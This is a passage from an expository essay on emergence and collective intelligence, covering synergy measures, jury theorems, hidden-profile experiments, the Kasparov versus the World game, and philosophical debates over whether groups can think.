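| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

All four rows are equally likely, and *T* is 1 in two of them, so the uncertainty about *T* is 1 bit. If someone sees that *A* is 0, only the top two rows remain. *T* is 0 in one and 1 in the other, so the uncertainty is still 1 bit. The same happens if *A* is 1. Coin *A* therefore carries 1 − 1 = 0 bits about the target, and by symmetry so does coin *B*. Someone who sees both coins knows the target, so the coins together carry 1 − 0 = 1 bit, all of it synergistic.

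Most cases are mixed. For example, a safe might open only if two keyholders both turn their keys, with each deciding by a coin toss. The safe opens a quarter of the time, so the uncertainty about whether it opens is about 0.81 bits. Seeing both keyholders removes all of that uncertainty. Seeing only one still helps, because if she doesn't turn her key, the safe stays shut. On average, seeing one keyholder removes about 0.31 bits. The amounts for the two keyholders separately add up to 0.62 bits, which is 0.19 less than seeing both together removes.

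Rosas and colleagues apply the same idea to systems that change over time. They call a feature of a whole causally emergent if it carries information about the system's future that no part carries by itself, and they prove that a system has such a feature exactly when its parts carry synergistic information about their own future. Measuring synergy directly takes a great deal of data and works only for small systems. For larger ones they offer a criterion that compares the whole with its parts:

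Ψ = *I*(*V*; *V*′) − [*I*(*X*₁; *V*′) + *I*(*X*₂; *V*′) + … + *I*(*X*ₙ; *V*′)]

Here *V* is a feature of the whole that one can calculate from the present state of the parts, such as the centre of a flock of birds. *V*′ is the same feature at a later time, and *X*₁ to *X*ₙ are the present states of the *n* parts. The term before the minus sign measures how well the feature predicts its own future. Each term in the brackets measures how well a single part predicts that future. If Ψ is above zero, the feature predicts its future better than all the single-part predictions added together, which is enough to establish causal emergence.

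For example, suppose someone tosses the two coins again every minute. If the coins matched before, the person keeps tossing until they match again, and if they differed, until they differ again. Let *V* be whether the coins match. *V* predicts its own next value perfectly, which gives 1 bit. Neither coin alone predicts anything about that value, so Ψ is 1 − (0 + 0) = 1.

A score below zero does not show that emergence is absent, because the formula subtracts redundant information (information that several parts carry at once) once for every part that has it. Suppose three watchkeepers each hold a card with the same order on it, either "yes" or "no" with equal probability. Each also has a coin. The order never changes, and every minute they toss the coins again in a way that keeps an odd number of heads odd and an even number even. Let *V* consist of both the order and whether the number of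 heads is odd. It carries 2 bits about its own future. Each card carries 1 of those bits, because it shows the order, and each coin carries none. Ψ is then 2 − (1 + 1 + 1) = −1. There is synergy, since no watchkeeper alone has any information about whether the number of heads is odd, but subtracting the order three times outweighs it.

Rosas and colleagues found something similar when they simulated flocks of ten birds. Each bird flew towards the centre of the flock, aligned its direction with its neighbours and avoided the nearest one. The researchers varied the strength of avoidance and used the flock's centre as *V*. At intermediate strengths, flocks formed and broke up, and Ψ was positive. When avoidance was very strong, the birds scattered and the centre became hard to predict. With no avoidance, the birds circled a slowly moving centre that was easy to predict, but each bird's position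 gave so much information about the centre that the sum in the brackets was larger still, which made Ψ negative. The researchers count this negative score as inconclusive.

This limitation is serious for anyone applying the criterion to well-organised teams. The repeated reports and the third bearing that help the *Palau*'s crew catch mistakes are also the sort of redundancy that lowers Ψ, so a careful crew could score lower than a careless one.

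The criterion concerns prediction, so a positive score from observational data alone can't show that the whole causes changes in its parts. Rosas and colleagues also require that *V* add nothing for someone who already knows the complete state of all the parts. Their version of emergence is therefore no more opposed to reduction than Wimsatt's, and a positive Ψ would not persuade a critic who says that the sailors do all the work.

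### Emergence without intelligence

Success in distributed problem-solving depends on how the parts connect, so every case of distributed intelligence involves emergence in Wimsatt's sense. Simple examples show that emergence is not enough for intelligence, though many people are tempted to infer intelligence from it.

The two coins have as much synergy as a pair of coins can have, but they have no goal, and no action of theirs could succeed or fail. Adding more parts or more complicated behaviour doesn't necessarily change this. When Rosas and colleagues tested the Game of Life, they placed two travelling patterns on a collision course in a grid of 225 cells and applied the rule 1,000 times. The types of pattern present at the start predicted the types present at the end, and Ψ was 0.58. They also tested recordings from 64 electrodes on a macaque's brain during a reaching task. For *V*,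 they used the wrist position that a statistical model inferred from the signals, and Ψ was again positive. The criterion detected emergence in both cases, but a positive result can't distinguish an animal controlling its arm from patterns moving across a grid.

A traffic jam is a good example of a system-level property that affects the system's parts and persists as they come and go. On a busy motorway, one driver brakes a little, the driver behind brakes harder, and a few cars later everyone has stopped. Cars leave the front of the jam and join the back, so the jam moves backwards while every car in it moves forwards. It can last long after the first driver has gone. The jam depends entirely on how the drivers respond to one another, but it serves none of their goals and delays their journeys home.

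A thermostat comes closer to intelligence because, unlike the jam, it succeeds at something. In an old-fashioned one, a metal strip bends as the room cools and closes a switch, which turns on the heater. As the room warms, the strip straightens and the heater goes off. The strip, the switch and the heater can keep a room at 20 degrees together, but none of them can do it alone. Their organisation is essential, because if someone wires the same parts so that the heater comes on in a warm room, the room keeps getting hotter. The heater and the room also affect each other continuously, so this system has the kind of feedback that interests Palermos.

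The thermostat succeeds at only one thing, however. Legg and Hutter's definition requires success across a wide range of environments, and a thermostat can't deal with a burst pipe or a window left open in January. Their measure has degrees, so we could credit the thermostat with a tiny amount of intelligence instead of none. That seems harmless, as long as we don't conclude that a large enough network of thermostats could do something as complex as running a hospital.

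To show that a group with emergent behaviour is intelligent as a group, one has to show that it succeeds at goals across varied problems, and that it does so because of its organisation. The last condition is easy to overlook when the other evidence is impressive. A consulting firm might have one brilliant partner who answers every client's question while nine colleagues gossip. The firm solves a wide variety of problems, and it has emergent behaviour, since rumours spread through the office in patterns that nobody planned. But the clients would get the same answers if the nine colleagues stopped talking to one another, so the emergent behaviour does not explain the firm's success.

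Changing the connections while keeping the same members would expose such a case, and measuring synergy does not replace that test. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies the whole-minus-parts criterion to groups of AI agents, and states that finding synergy among them is not a claim that they outperform a single agent.

The word "emergence" is even less helpful to someone who wants to build an intelligent system. Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, pointed out that it would be convenient if intelligence arose from randomly connected neurons as snowflakes and whirlpools arise from water molecules. An engineer could then join enough artificial neurons together and wait for them to think. But he complained that the concept of emergence gives no guidance on how to build such a system and no insight into why it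 would work. He suspected that this vagueness was part of its appeal, because it offers "a reassuring fog in which to hide the soul" to people who dislike mechanical explanations of the mind.

Hillis thought that symbolic reasoning might be an emergent property of some simpler system. He wanted builders to ask questions that experiments could answer, such as how much information a person's knowledge contains and how quickly a machine would need to access it. He guessed from experiments on memory that an intelligent machine would need about a billion bits of storage, give or take a factor of a hundred.

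Language models have since made part of his complaint look too pessimistic, because engineers have built very capable networks without first understanding intelligence. They did it by training the networks, repeatedly adjusting the connections to improve a measured score, rather than by connecting units at random and waiting. They got neither the score nor the method of adjustment from the idea of emergence, which still doesn't explain why the trained networks work so well.

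## When a group of people is more capable than its members

Whether a group is more capable than its members depends on whether we compare it with their average, with the best member, or with what they know between them. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each answer 20 quiz questions alone. Ann gets 14 right, Ben 11 and Cara 8, and at least one of them is right on 17 of the questions. If they scored 13 as a team, they would beat their average of 11 but not Ann's 14, and they would fall well short of the 17 they knew between them.

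### What to compare a group with

The average member is the easiest to beat. When people estimate a quantity and someone averages their guesses, the result can't be further from the truth than the members are on average. If *T* is the true value and *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the guesses, then

|(*g*₁ + … + *g*ₙ)/*n* − *T*| ≤ (|*g*₁ − *T*| + … + |*g*ₙ − *T*|)/*n*.

Averaging people's guesses partly cancels errors in opposite directions, but not errors in the same direction. Three people might guess that a 20-kilogram suitcase weighs 17, 18 and 28 kilograms. Their average guess is 21, which is closer than any of the three guesses. If they guess 22, 24 and 32 instead, the average is 26, which is off by 6 kilograms, the same as the average of their separate errors. The average guess can never be further off than the separate guesses are on average, so we learn nothing from hearing that an averaged crowd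 did at least as well as its typical member.

Outperforming its best member is harder for a group than outperforming its average member. It often matters more in practice, since an employer could just ask the best member, if they knew in advance who that was. If ten equally able people take a short test, one of them will probably come top by luck, and it would be a mistake to treat that person's score as a measure of skill when comparing it with the group's. It is fairer to pick the best member using one set of questions and compare that person with the group on another.

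A third baseline is the same people working apart, with someone pooling their answers afterwards. Comparing the group with this baseline isolates what interaction adds. In *Does Group Participation When Using Brainstorming Facilitate or Inhibit Creative Thinking?*, Taylor, Berry and Block (1958) found that groups of four thought of more ideas than one person did, but only about half as many as were on the combined lists of four people working alone. Whether the experiment supports brainstorming in groups therefore depends on which baseline is used.

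The rule for pooling matters too. Combining lists of ideas is easy, but Ann, Ben and Cara could reach 17 only if someone could tell which of their answers was right. That is realistic for a crossword clue, where people usually recognise the answer once they hear it. Jurors can't check a verdict in this way, so a majority vote is a fairer baseline for them. (Tests of AI groups use similar baselines, ideally with the same amount of computation on both sides.)

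### How a majority can be wiser than its voters

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the best-known argument for pooling votes in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it in modern form. A group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and the voters are right or wrong independently. Under these conditions, the majority's probability of being right rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

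If three people vote independently and each is right 60% of the time, the probability that all three are right is 0.6³ = 0.216. The probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, because any of the three could be the one who is wrong. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. With 11 voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. The more voters there are, the closer the share of correct votes tends to be to 60%, which is enough for a majority. If each voter were right only 40% of the time, a majority of three would be right 35.2% of the time, so the group would be less accurate than its members.

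Condorcet's voters are all equally good, so a majority that beats the average member also beats the best. When voters are unequal, a majority can beat the average member but not the best. If one voter is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right 79.2% of the time. That is better than their average of 70%, but worse than the 90% they would get by letting the first voter decide.

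The assumption of independence is even more easily violated. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but it doesn't make their errors independent, because the same things may have influenced them all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even noise or heat in the room. If a witness lies convincingly, twelve jurors who never speak to each other may all believe him, so if one juror is mistaken, the others are more likely to be mistaken too.

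A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time on the three quarters of questions that are straightforward, but only 30% of the time on the remaining quarter, which are misleading. The voters err independently within each kind of question. Their average accuracy is still 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6, so individual scores could not distinguish them from Condorcet's voters.

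| Number of voters | Majority correct, all errors independent | Majority correct, a quarter of questions misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 64.2% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 71.1% |
| 101 | 98% | 75% |

A large majority is almost certain to get the straightforward questions right and the misleading ones wrong, so no majority, however large, is right more than 75% of the time. With three voters the two columns are nearly the same, so an experimenter who tested only small groups might not notice the difference.

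A large group can also do worse than one of its typical members. If each voter is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the other half, one voter is right 67.5% of the time overall. A majority vote in a very large group gets the first half right and the second half wrong, so the group is right 50% of the time.

Voters' errors may be independent if we consider only cases in which the common influences are the same, such as all trials with a lying witness. But in some of these cases the voters will be wrong more often than right, which violates Condorcet's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It defends the claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable, but rejects the conclusion that huge groups are infallible. It helps if voters are, say, 70% accurate at least as often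 as they are 30% accurate. The voters in the last example don't meet this condition, but those in the table do, and their majority keeps getting more accurate as the group grows, though only towards 75%.

### When each member holds part of the evidence

Voting combines opinions that people already have, so it doesn't help if the evidence is scattered so that everyone starts with the wrong opinion. Suppose a committee of four has to choose between two candidates. The first has eight good points and four bad ones. The second has four of each, so the first is better. But every member knows all four of the first candidate's bad points and only two of the good ones, a different two for each member. They also all know the second candidate's four good points, but each knows only one of the bad ones. All four would vote for the second candidate. To discover their mistake, they have to tell each other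 what they know.

Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, gave groups of four students a similar problem, choosing a student president from three invented candidates. When every student had read all the information about the candidates, about two thirds of them preferred the best one before the discussion, and 83% of the groups chose him. When the same information was spread across the four students, only 18% of the groups chose him. Together, the students in these groups still had all the facts they needed, but the groups mostly chose the candidate who had been most popular before the discussion.

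Part of the explanation is probability, as Stasser and Titus later argued. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows has a 30% chance of coming up. A fact that all four know comes up unless all four fail to mention it, so its chance is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. In a group of six, the chance rises to about 88% for a fact everyone knows but stays at 30% for a fact only one member knows. *Information Sampling in Structured and Unstructured Discussions of Three- and Six-Person Groups* (Stasser, Taylor and Hanna, 1989) reports a gap of this kind. The groups discussed 46% of the shared information and 18% of the unshared information, and the gap was wider in the six-person groups.

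The students also had preferences, and people tend to bring up facts that support what they already think. If the members begin by announcing their choices and they agree, they have little reason to keep looking. Even sharing all the facts may not be enough. In *Preference-Consistent Evaluation of Information in the Hidden Profile Paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) gave individuals the record of a discussion in which all the facts came out. Many still held to their first choice because they judged the facts that supported it to be more important.

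These results are robust in the laboratory. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had full information. But the experimenters designed the problems to make first impressions misleading, and the experiments don't show how often real committees face such problems.

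The navigation team on the *Palau* also had unshared information, since each observer had a bearing that no one else could see. Each observer reported his bearing every time because that was his job. The students had no such roles, and nobody had told them that the others in their group knew different things. Their failure is evidence about free discussion, and the same students might have done much better with a different procedure.

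### Is there a general ability in groups?

A committee that handles a hidden profile well might be poor at everything else. Woolley and colleagues wanted to know whether some groups are better at tasks in general, as some individuals are. In two experiments, 699 people worked in groups of two to five. According to Baltzersen, their tasks included thinking of uses for a brick, solving visual puzzles from an intelligence test, planning a shopping trip as if the members shared a house, and typing a long text together.

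Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Woolley and colleagues used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for many correlations. In the first experiment, with 40 groups of three, one factor accounted for 43% of the variance in the groups' scores, and the next accounted for 18%. The researchers called the first factor *c*, for collective intelligence, by analogy with the general factor *g* that Spearman found in individuals.

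The figure of 43% sounds larger than it is. If *k* tasks all correlate with each other to the same degree *r*, the first factor (calculated in the simplest way) accounts for a share of the variance equal to

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*.

The first analysis used five tasks, so even completely unrelated scores would give 20%. To reach 43%, the tasks need an average correlation of only about 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. That is a real tendency, but a group's result on one task would still be a poor guide to its result on the next.

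Surprisingly, *c* was only weakly related to the average intelligence of a group's members (a correlation of 0.15) or to that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It was more closely related to how well the members could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and it was higher in groups whose members took turns speaking more equally. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because women did better on the photograph test. Baltzersen adds that *c* has predicted how well groups play checkers against a computer, solve architectural design problems and perform in online video games.

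Even if all of this is right, it doesn't show that groups are more capable than their members, because factor analysis compares groups with one another, not with their members. The scores could contain a strong general factor even if every group in an experiment did worse than its best member would have done alone. The evidence for *c* bears on whether a group can be called "intelligent" in the psychologist's sense.

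Critics have questioned whether the factor exists and whether it is independent of individual ability. Credé and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed existing data and argued that the correlations between tasks were too weak to support a single general factor. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and reached almost the opposite conclusion from Woolley and colleagues. Individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences in ability between Bates and Gupta's groups, and neither turn-taking nor the number of women had the predicted effect.

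*Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis of 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and the way members worked together predicted this factor better than their individual skill did. This makes it harder to dismiss *c* as an accident of one small sample. However, the team included two of the original researchers, Woolley and Malone, so it was not an outside check. It seems fairly likely that some groups are generally better than others, at least on tasks like these. How much of the difference comes from having clever members is less settled.

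### Kasparov versus the World

Laboratory groups are small and work for a few hours. In 1999, a much larger group played a four-month chess game over the internet against Garry Kasparov, then the world champion. Anyone could vote on the group's moves. Kasparov won after 62 moves. The game is hard to classify because the crowd lost but played far better than almost anyone expected.

*The Greatest Game in the History of Chess* (Krush and Regan, 1999) describes how the World Team chose its moves against Kasparov. Every other day at three in the afternoon, New York time, Microsoft posted Kasparov's latest move on its gaming site, with recommendations from four young coaches. People had until nine the next morning to vote, and the team played the most popular move. Microsoft also provided an online forum. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) reports that there were about 5,000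 voters, 90 to 95 per cent of whom saw only the coaches' moves. The rest gathered around the forum, where 10 to 20 people became regular and respected analysts.

One of the coaches, Irina Krush, was 15 and had recently become US women's champion. She was much weaker than Kasparov, and weaker than several of the people advising the team. But she read the forum, wrote to stronger players, and kept a public "analysis tree" that set out possible moves, the replies to them and the best arguments for each. Nielsen, in *Kasparov versus the World*, argues that this tree was critical because it saved people from exploring lines that others had already refuted and gave everyone the same starting point for discussion. From the tenth move to the fiftieth, the World Team always played the move she recommended, even when the other coaches disagreed. The former champion Anatoly Karpov had easily beaten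 the crowd in an earlier game of this type, which had less coordination.

Kasparov called the game the greatest in the history of chess, but he later wrote a book about it and had some reason to praise it. The moves are better evidence of how well the World played. According to Marko and Haworth, analysis after the game suggested that the World could still have drawn at move 54. Even after its mistake there, the shortest forced win they cite was 83 moves long.

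The World Team clearly outplayed its average voter. Nielsen notes that on one move, 2.4 per cent of the votes were for moves that the rules of chess don't allow. He also makes the much stronger claim that the team was better than any individual player on it. A tournament player who commented on his essay disagreed, saying that the crowd contributed little. In his view, Krush and a few strong grandmasters found the moves, most voters followed them, and the foolish votes did no harm because they were spread over many moves. He also pointed out that slow play narrows the gap between a champion and everyone else, because anyone can consult books and try out moves on a real board. In an ordinary game, Kasparov's ability to calculate in his head gives him a great advantage.

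The commenter is probably right about most of the 5,000 voters, but the record doesn't support the idea that Krush was playing alone. She found the team's most celebrated move, the tenth, herself, but it was possible only because the voters had earlier chosen a different sixth move from the one she preferred. The English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman first proposed the fifteenth move. For the sixteenth, Krush and Regan recount that the Russian grandmaster Alexander Khalifman corrected one of her assessments by email, which led her to reconsider the move that the team finally played. The contributors interacted in the full sense, but they were a group of perhaps a few dozen people, very different from "the World".

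Nobody tested Nielsen's claim about the best member. That would require Khalifman, or someone equally strong, to play more than one game alone against Kasparov, at the same slow pace and with the same computers. Kasparov himself had assistants and read the team's public discussions during the game, so he wasn't quite playing alone.

A team can be better than everyone on it and still lose to a stronger opponent. Kasparov wasn't a member of the World Team, so his win doesn't prove that many minds can't outplay one. The last moves do show how the team's organisation failed.

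Marko and Haworth divide the coaches' task into finding the right move and getting people to vote for it. At move 51, the forum's analysts had found a reply that later analysis confirmed as a draw, and Krush recommended it. It narrowly lost the vote to another coach's suggestion, which had much less analysis behind it. Some people claimed to have rigged the vote. Microsoft said this was impossible, but two moves later a forum member showed it could be done by casting about 5 per cent of the votes himself, for a move that gave away the queen. At move 52 Krush's choice lost again, this time to a move that two other coaches and the game's moderator preferred. The situation resembles a hidden profile, because the best analysis was on the forum and most voters never saw it. Marko and Haworth complain that nothing officially connected the forum to the coaches and voters. They also think the coaches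 worked too independently of one another. Independence helps when a vote only has to average out errors, but here it meant that some coaches made recommendations without knowing what the others had found.

Computers have since shown that the World could still have drawn after both of those votes. The decisive mistake came at move 54 and had a different cause. The voters chose a move that Krush recommended over one suggested by Étienne Bacrot, another of the coaches, that would have drawn. They had followed Krush for most of the game. Their trust in her had allowed thousands of people to play as a coherent team, but it also made their votes depend on her judgment, so when she was wrong, most of them were too.

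## Whether the group itself thinks

Saying that the World Team preferred one move or overlooked another is usually shorthand for what Krush, the other coaches and the voters did. But some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that such sentences can be literally true of certain groups, because those groups remember things or hold beliefs as groups.

### The argument from capacities

Theiner, Allen and Goldstone (2010), in *Recognizing group cognition*, argue for group cognition without first defining cognition in general. They start from particular capacities that psychologists already study in individuals. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

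- Remembering and solving problems are cognitive capacities, so whatever has them has cognition.
- Some groups have these capacities because of how their members are organised.
- Those groups therefore have cognition of their own.

The second premise relies on Wimsatt's conditions to exclude groups that merely add up their members' work. The test for whether a group has a capacity is the social parity principle, which compares the group with a person. Under this principle, a group is performing a cognitive process if it handles a task through a process that we would call cognitive if it happened in someone's head.

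They cite four kinds of evidence, which Ludwig describes in detail in *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* before attacking the argument. One is a model of people crossing a university lawn between buildings. Walkers want a short route, but they also prefer grass that others have trodden flat. If the grass wears down and recovers at suitable rates, the paths come close to the shortest network that connects all the buildings. Finding that network is a hard mathematical problem. For four buildings at the corners of a square with 100-metre sides, two diagonal paths total about 283 metres, but the best network totals about 273. It has a short central path that forks at each end. A walk between opposite corners is about 16 metres longer on this network than along a diagonal, so nobody would find it by looking for their own shortest route.

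In a second case, people in a network each try to choose a colour that differs from their neighbours' colours. Groups usually succeed, but some networks are harder than others, and letting members see more of the network can slow the group down. Theiner and his co-authors conclude that the group's ability doesn't follow in any simple way from its members' abilities.

The third case is a number game that 106 people played in 18 groups. A computer picked a target between 51 and 100, and each member entered a number from 0 to 50, aiming for the group's total to equal it. Suppose five players learn that their total is 10 too low. If all five add 10, they overshoot by 40, but if only one does, they hit the target. Over repeated games, some players came to react strongly to such feedback and others hardly at all, and this helped their groups improve.

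The last case is transactive memory, Daniel Wegner's term for the shared remembering that Rudy and Lulu do. When several people assemble a radio, each remembers some of the steps and knows whom to ask about the rest. Groups that train together do better than groups whose members train separately. The group can store, find and use information, which is what Theiner and colleagues require of a memory. They call anyone who rules out group cognition in advance a "demergentist", and argue that such a person has to explain why cognition should be limited to individuals.

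### Many agents without a further thinker

Ludwig accepts that groups do all these things and that a group could in principle have a mind, but he denies that the examples give any reason to believe that any group does. He holds that group-level cognition requires the group to have states with original intentionality, which represent something without depending on anyone's interpretation. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but the tree has no belief about its age that could be mistaken.

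Ludwig holds that a system solves a problem only if it represents the problem and tries to solve it. The walkers are the easiest case for him to reject, because none of them is trying to shorten the network. Similarly, someone who finds buried treasure on a walk has not worked out how to pay off the mortgage. If university planners choose the grass to produce an efficient network, the planners have solved the problem. Ludwig's standard is much stricter than Legg and Hutter's functional definition of intelligence, but the walkers are a poor example by either standard, since it is hard to say whose goal a short network would be.

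In the other cases the members do share a goal. Ludwig thinks that the grammar of "we" misleads people about them. Compare this argument:

- A group lifted the piano.
- If one person had lifted it, that person would have been the agent who lifted it.
- So the group was itself an agent, over and above its members.

The premises can be true and the conclusion false. Four people lifting a piano don't need a fifth, very muscular agent called "the four of us". Ludwig puts this in terms of events. "We lifted the piano", on the reading where we did it together, means

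there is an event *e* such that, for each *x* of us, *x* is an agent of *e*, and *e* is the piano's going up.

The only agents in this formula are the members. If "for each *x* of us" comes first, each person has their own event, and the sentence means that we each lifted the piano separately. The members are also the only agents in "We solved the crossword", even if nobody could have solved it alone.

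The social parity principle was meant to justify the step from joint work to group cognition. Ludwig replies that the principle depends on what makes two processes the same. If the same inputs and outputs are enough, a group that colours a network does what a person would do, but by that standard Ned Block's lookup-table machine also thinks. If the steps in between matter too, the group may not be doing what a person does. A person colouring a ring of ten points can see that two colours will alternate all the way round, while each member of a group may only be avoiding the neighbours' colours. Imagining the group's process inside a head doesn't tell us whether it is cognitive.

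A position between these two readings is possible. A model can describe the steps of a process without mentioning neurons or people, as Goldstone and Theiner's models of evidence accumulation and competing options do. This is progress, because Ludwig had complained that the earlier examples included no such model. Goldstone and Theiner add that individuals' great abilities don't make group cognition unnecessary, because clever people can be the parts of a clever group. Still, the same mathematics can describe a system whose running total means nothing to the system itself, so Ludwig's question about representation remains open.

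Memory is probably the best case for the defenders. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Outer Workings of Interacting Minds* describes how people who recall things together change one another's memories, and can come to organise their recall in the same way. These effects can't be inferred from how individuals perform alone. However, Pavitt warns in *Do Interacting Groups Perform Better Than Aggregates of Individuals?* that applying concepts from individual psychology to groups risks reviving the discredited idea of a group mind. Ludwig's explanation of the radio needs only the members' memories and their habit of prompting one another. The research shows that this prompting can have surprising effects, but not that anything besides the members remembers.

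### What would a group's beliefs explain?

Rupert argues in *Against Group Cognitive States* that groups have cognitive states only if those states help to explain intelligent behaviour, whatever the grammar of our sentences about groups suggests. Suppose we say that Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system, and Sally receives a job offer, an office key and a salary. Members of a committee voted to hire her, someone wrote the letter, and someone else arranged the payments. Their beliefs and intentions, together with letters and computers, explain everything that happened to Sally. An intention of Microsoft's own would explain nothing more, so Rupert tentatively concludes that there isn't one.

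The psychologists Robert Goldstone and Todd Gureckis object that this reasoning would eliminate individual minds too, because neurons could in principle explain everything Sally does. Rupert answers first that people have independent evidence of their own mental states, partly from experience. His second answer, on which he puts more weight, distinguishes explanations of the same kind from explanations of different kinds. Psychologists find patterns in behaviour that would look disordered if described in terms of neurons. But the committee members' intentions are already psychological, so a group intention would only add another explanation of the same kind. Similarly, if three teenagers emptied the fridge because each was hungry, there is no need to say that the household was hungry too.

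In an online discussion of *How to Argue for Group Cognition* (2012), Theiner maintains that whatever protects an individual's mental states from this sort of redundancy should also protect a group's. One strategy he mentions is to consider what would have happened in different circumstances. If Sally had refused the job, Microsoft would probably have hired someone else. If half the committee had left, their replacements would probably have kept recruiting programmers. Unlike a list of particular employees, an intention of Microsoft's would explain why the hiring continues through these changes.

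This is a good reason to talk about Microsoft's plans, but less clearly a reason to credit the company with a mental state. A written plan, a budget and managers who expect their successors to follow both would also keep the hiring going. Rupert's test is empirical, and he allows that future research could find something that group states explain.

### Huebner's more demanding account

Bryce Huebner argues that groups can have minds, but he excludes groups that merely combine attitudes their members already have. According to Tollefsen, he does so because the members' attitudes would fully explain what such a group does. His argument starts from a theory that a person's mind is a collection of simple, specialised mechanisms, none of which understands what the person is doing. On this view, a group could have a mind if its members played similar roles.

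Huebner sets three requirements for the organisation of such a group. It must contain units that each specialise in their own task. Local connections between the units must combine their results into larger representations. Each connection must also have what he calls a trading language, which lets one unit use another's results without information about how the other produced them. In addition to meeting these requirements, the group must pursue goals flexibly enough that observers can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires.

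A crime scene investigation team is one of Huebner's better candidates for a group mind. A pathologist might estimate the time of death, while a firearms examiner matches a bullet to a gun. Neither needs to know how the other works, and their reports feed into an account of the crime. Large research groups in particle physics may come close too. Honeybee colonies have minds only in a minimal sense, since what they represent is tied to their immediate surroundings and has no language-like structure. Huebner expects few real groups to meet his requirements in full.

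The account partly answers Rupert's worry, because specialists with narrow tasks have no beliefs about the whole case that could replace the group's. But a chief investigator who reads and understands the final account does have such beliefs, as did the forewoman who read all twelve summaries. The best candidates for group minds are therefore groups in which no member understands the whole problem. Huebner doubts that such groups know anything. He asks why we should call a huge scientific collaboration's result knowledge if no one in it can check or answer for that result. Tollefsen replies that a group's knowledge might come from a reliable process, even if no one can state the full justification.

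Huebner's view of transactive memory is also mixed. In the discussion with Theiner, he doubted that Wegner's cases involved collective memory states, but *Transactive Memory Reconstructed* offers a "limited defense" of the phenomenon based on research into how individuals remember events.

### Three judges and a contradiction

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit approach group minds through a problem about voting. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. Let *P* be "there was a valid contract" and *Q* be "the defendant did what the contract forbade". The defendant is liable exactly when both are true.

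| | *P* | *Q* | *P* and *Q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent. But if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant broke it, and that these two things are not both true. This is the discursive dilemma. The court could not write a coherent judgment on that basis, and a later court would not know which part to follow.

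A different voting threshold doesn't help. As Theiner mentions, List has shown that no procedure can guarantee a consistent view on every question while meeting three natural conditions: that it work for any consistent opinions the members hold, treat the members equally, and treat every proposition alike.

The case of the three judges shows why. If a procedure treats all judges alike and all propositions alike, whether the court accepts a proposition can depend only on how many judges accept it. If two votes are enough, the court accepts *P* and accepts *Q*, so it has to accept "*P* and *Q*". But two judges accept the denial of "*P* and *Q*", so the court has to accept that too. If two votes are not enough, the court rejects *P* and has to accept "not *P*", which has only one vote. One vote must therefore be enough, so the court accepts "*P* and *Q*" even though it has rejected *P*.

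To avoid the contradiction, the court has to give up one of the conditions. It could vote only on *P* and *Q* and derive the verdict from those votes, but then it would find the defendant liable although two of the three judges disagree. It could vote only on liability, but then it would have no agreed reasons for its verdict. Or it could let one judge decide everything, which is consistent but makes little use of the other two.

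List and Pettit infer that a group with consistent views on connected questions must sometimes disagree with most of its members on one of those questions. It can even disagree with every member. Suppose a defendant is liable only if three conditions are met, and each of three judges rejects a different condition. Each condition then has a majority of two, so a court that votes on the conditions will find the defendant liable, although all three judges think he is not. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that the members' attitudes determine the group's, but that the relation can be holistic, so that the court's view on liability depends on what the judges think about the conditions.

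This refutes the idea that a group's view on any question is just its members' majority view. Critics don't accept that it also shows the group has a mind. Two judges might find the verdict surprising, but they can explain it completely by reporting how everyone voted and which procedure they had agreed to follow. A clerk with a spreadsheet could apply the same procedure and get the same consistent verdict. In the discussion with Theiner, Huebner says that treating these patterns of decision as evidence of collective mentality relies on too thin an account of beliefs and decisions.

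### Can a room understand Chinese?

A judge who rules on a contract normally understands it, but the man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules to produce answers he doesn't understand. The systems reply is that he is only one part of what produces them, and that if anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system, including the rulebook and the paper he writes on.

The reply is right that the man's ignorance doesn't settle the question. Inferring that the room understands nothing because he understands nothing would be the fallacy of composition. Searle answered by changing the story so that the man memorises the rulebook, does all the work in his head and leaves the room. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know which symbol means "rice".

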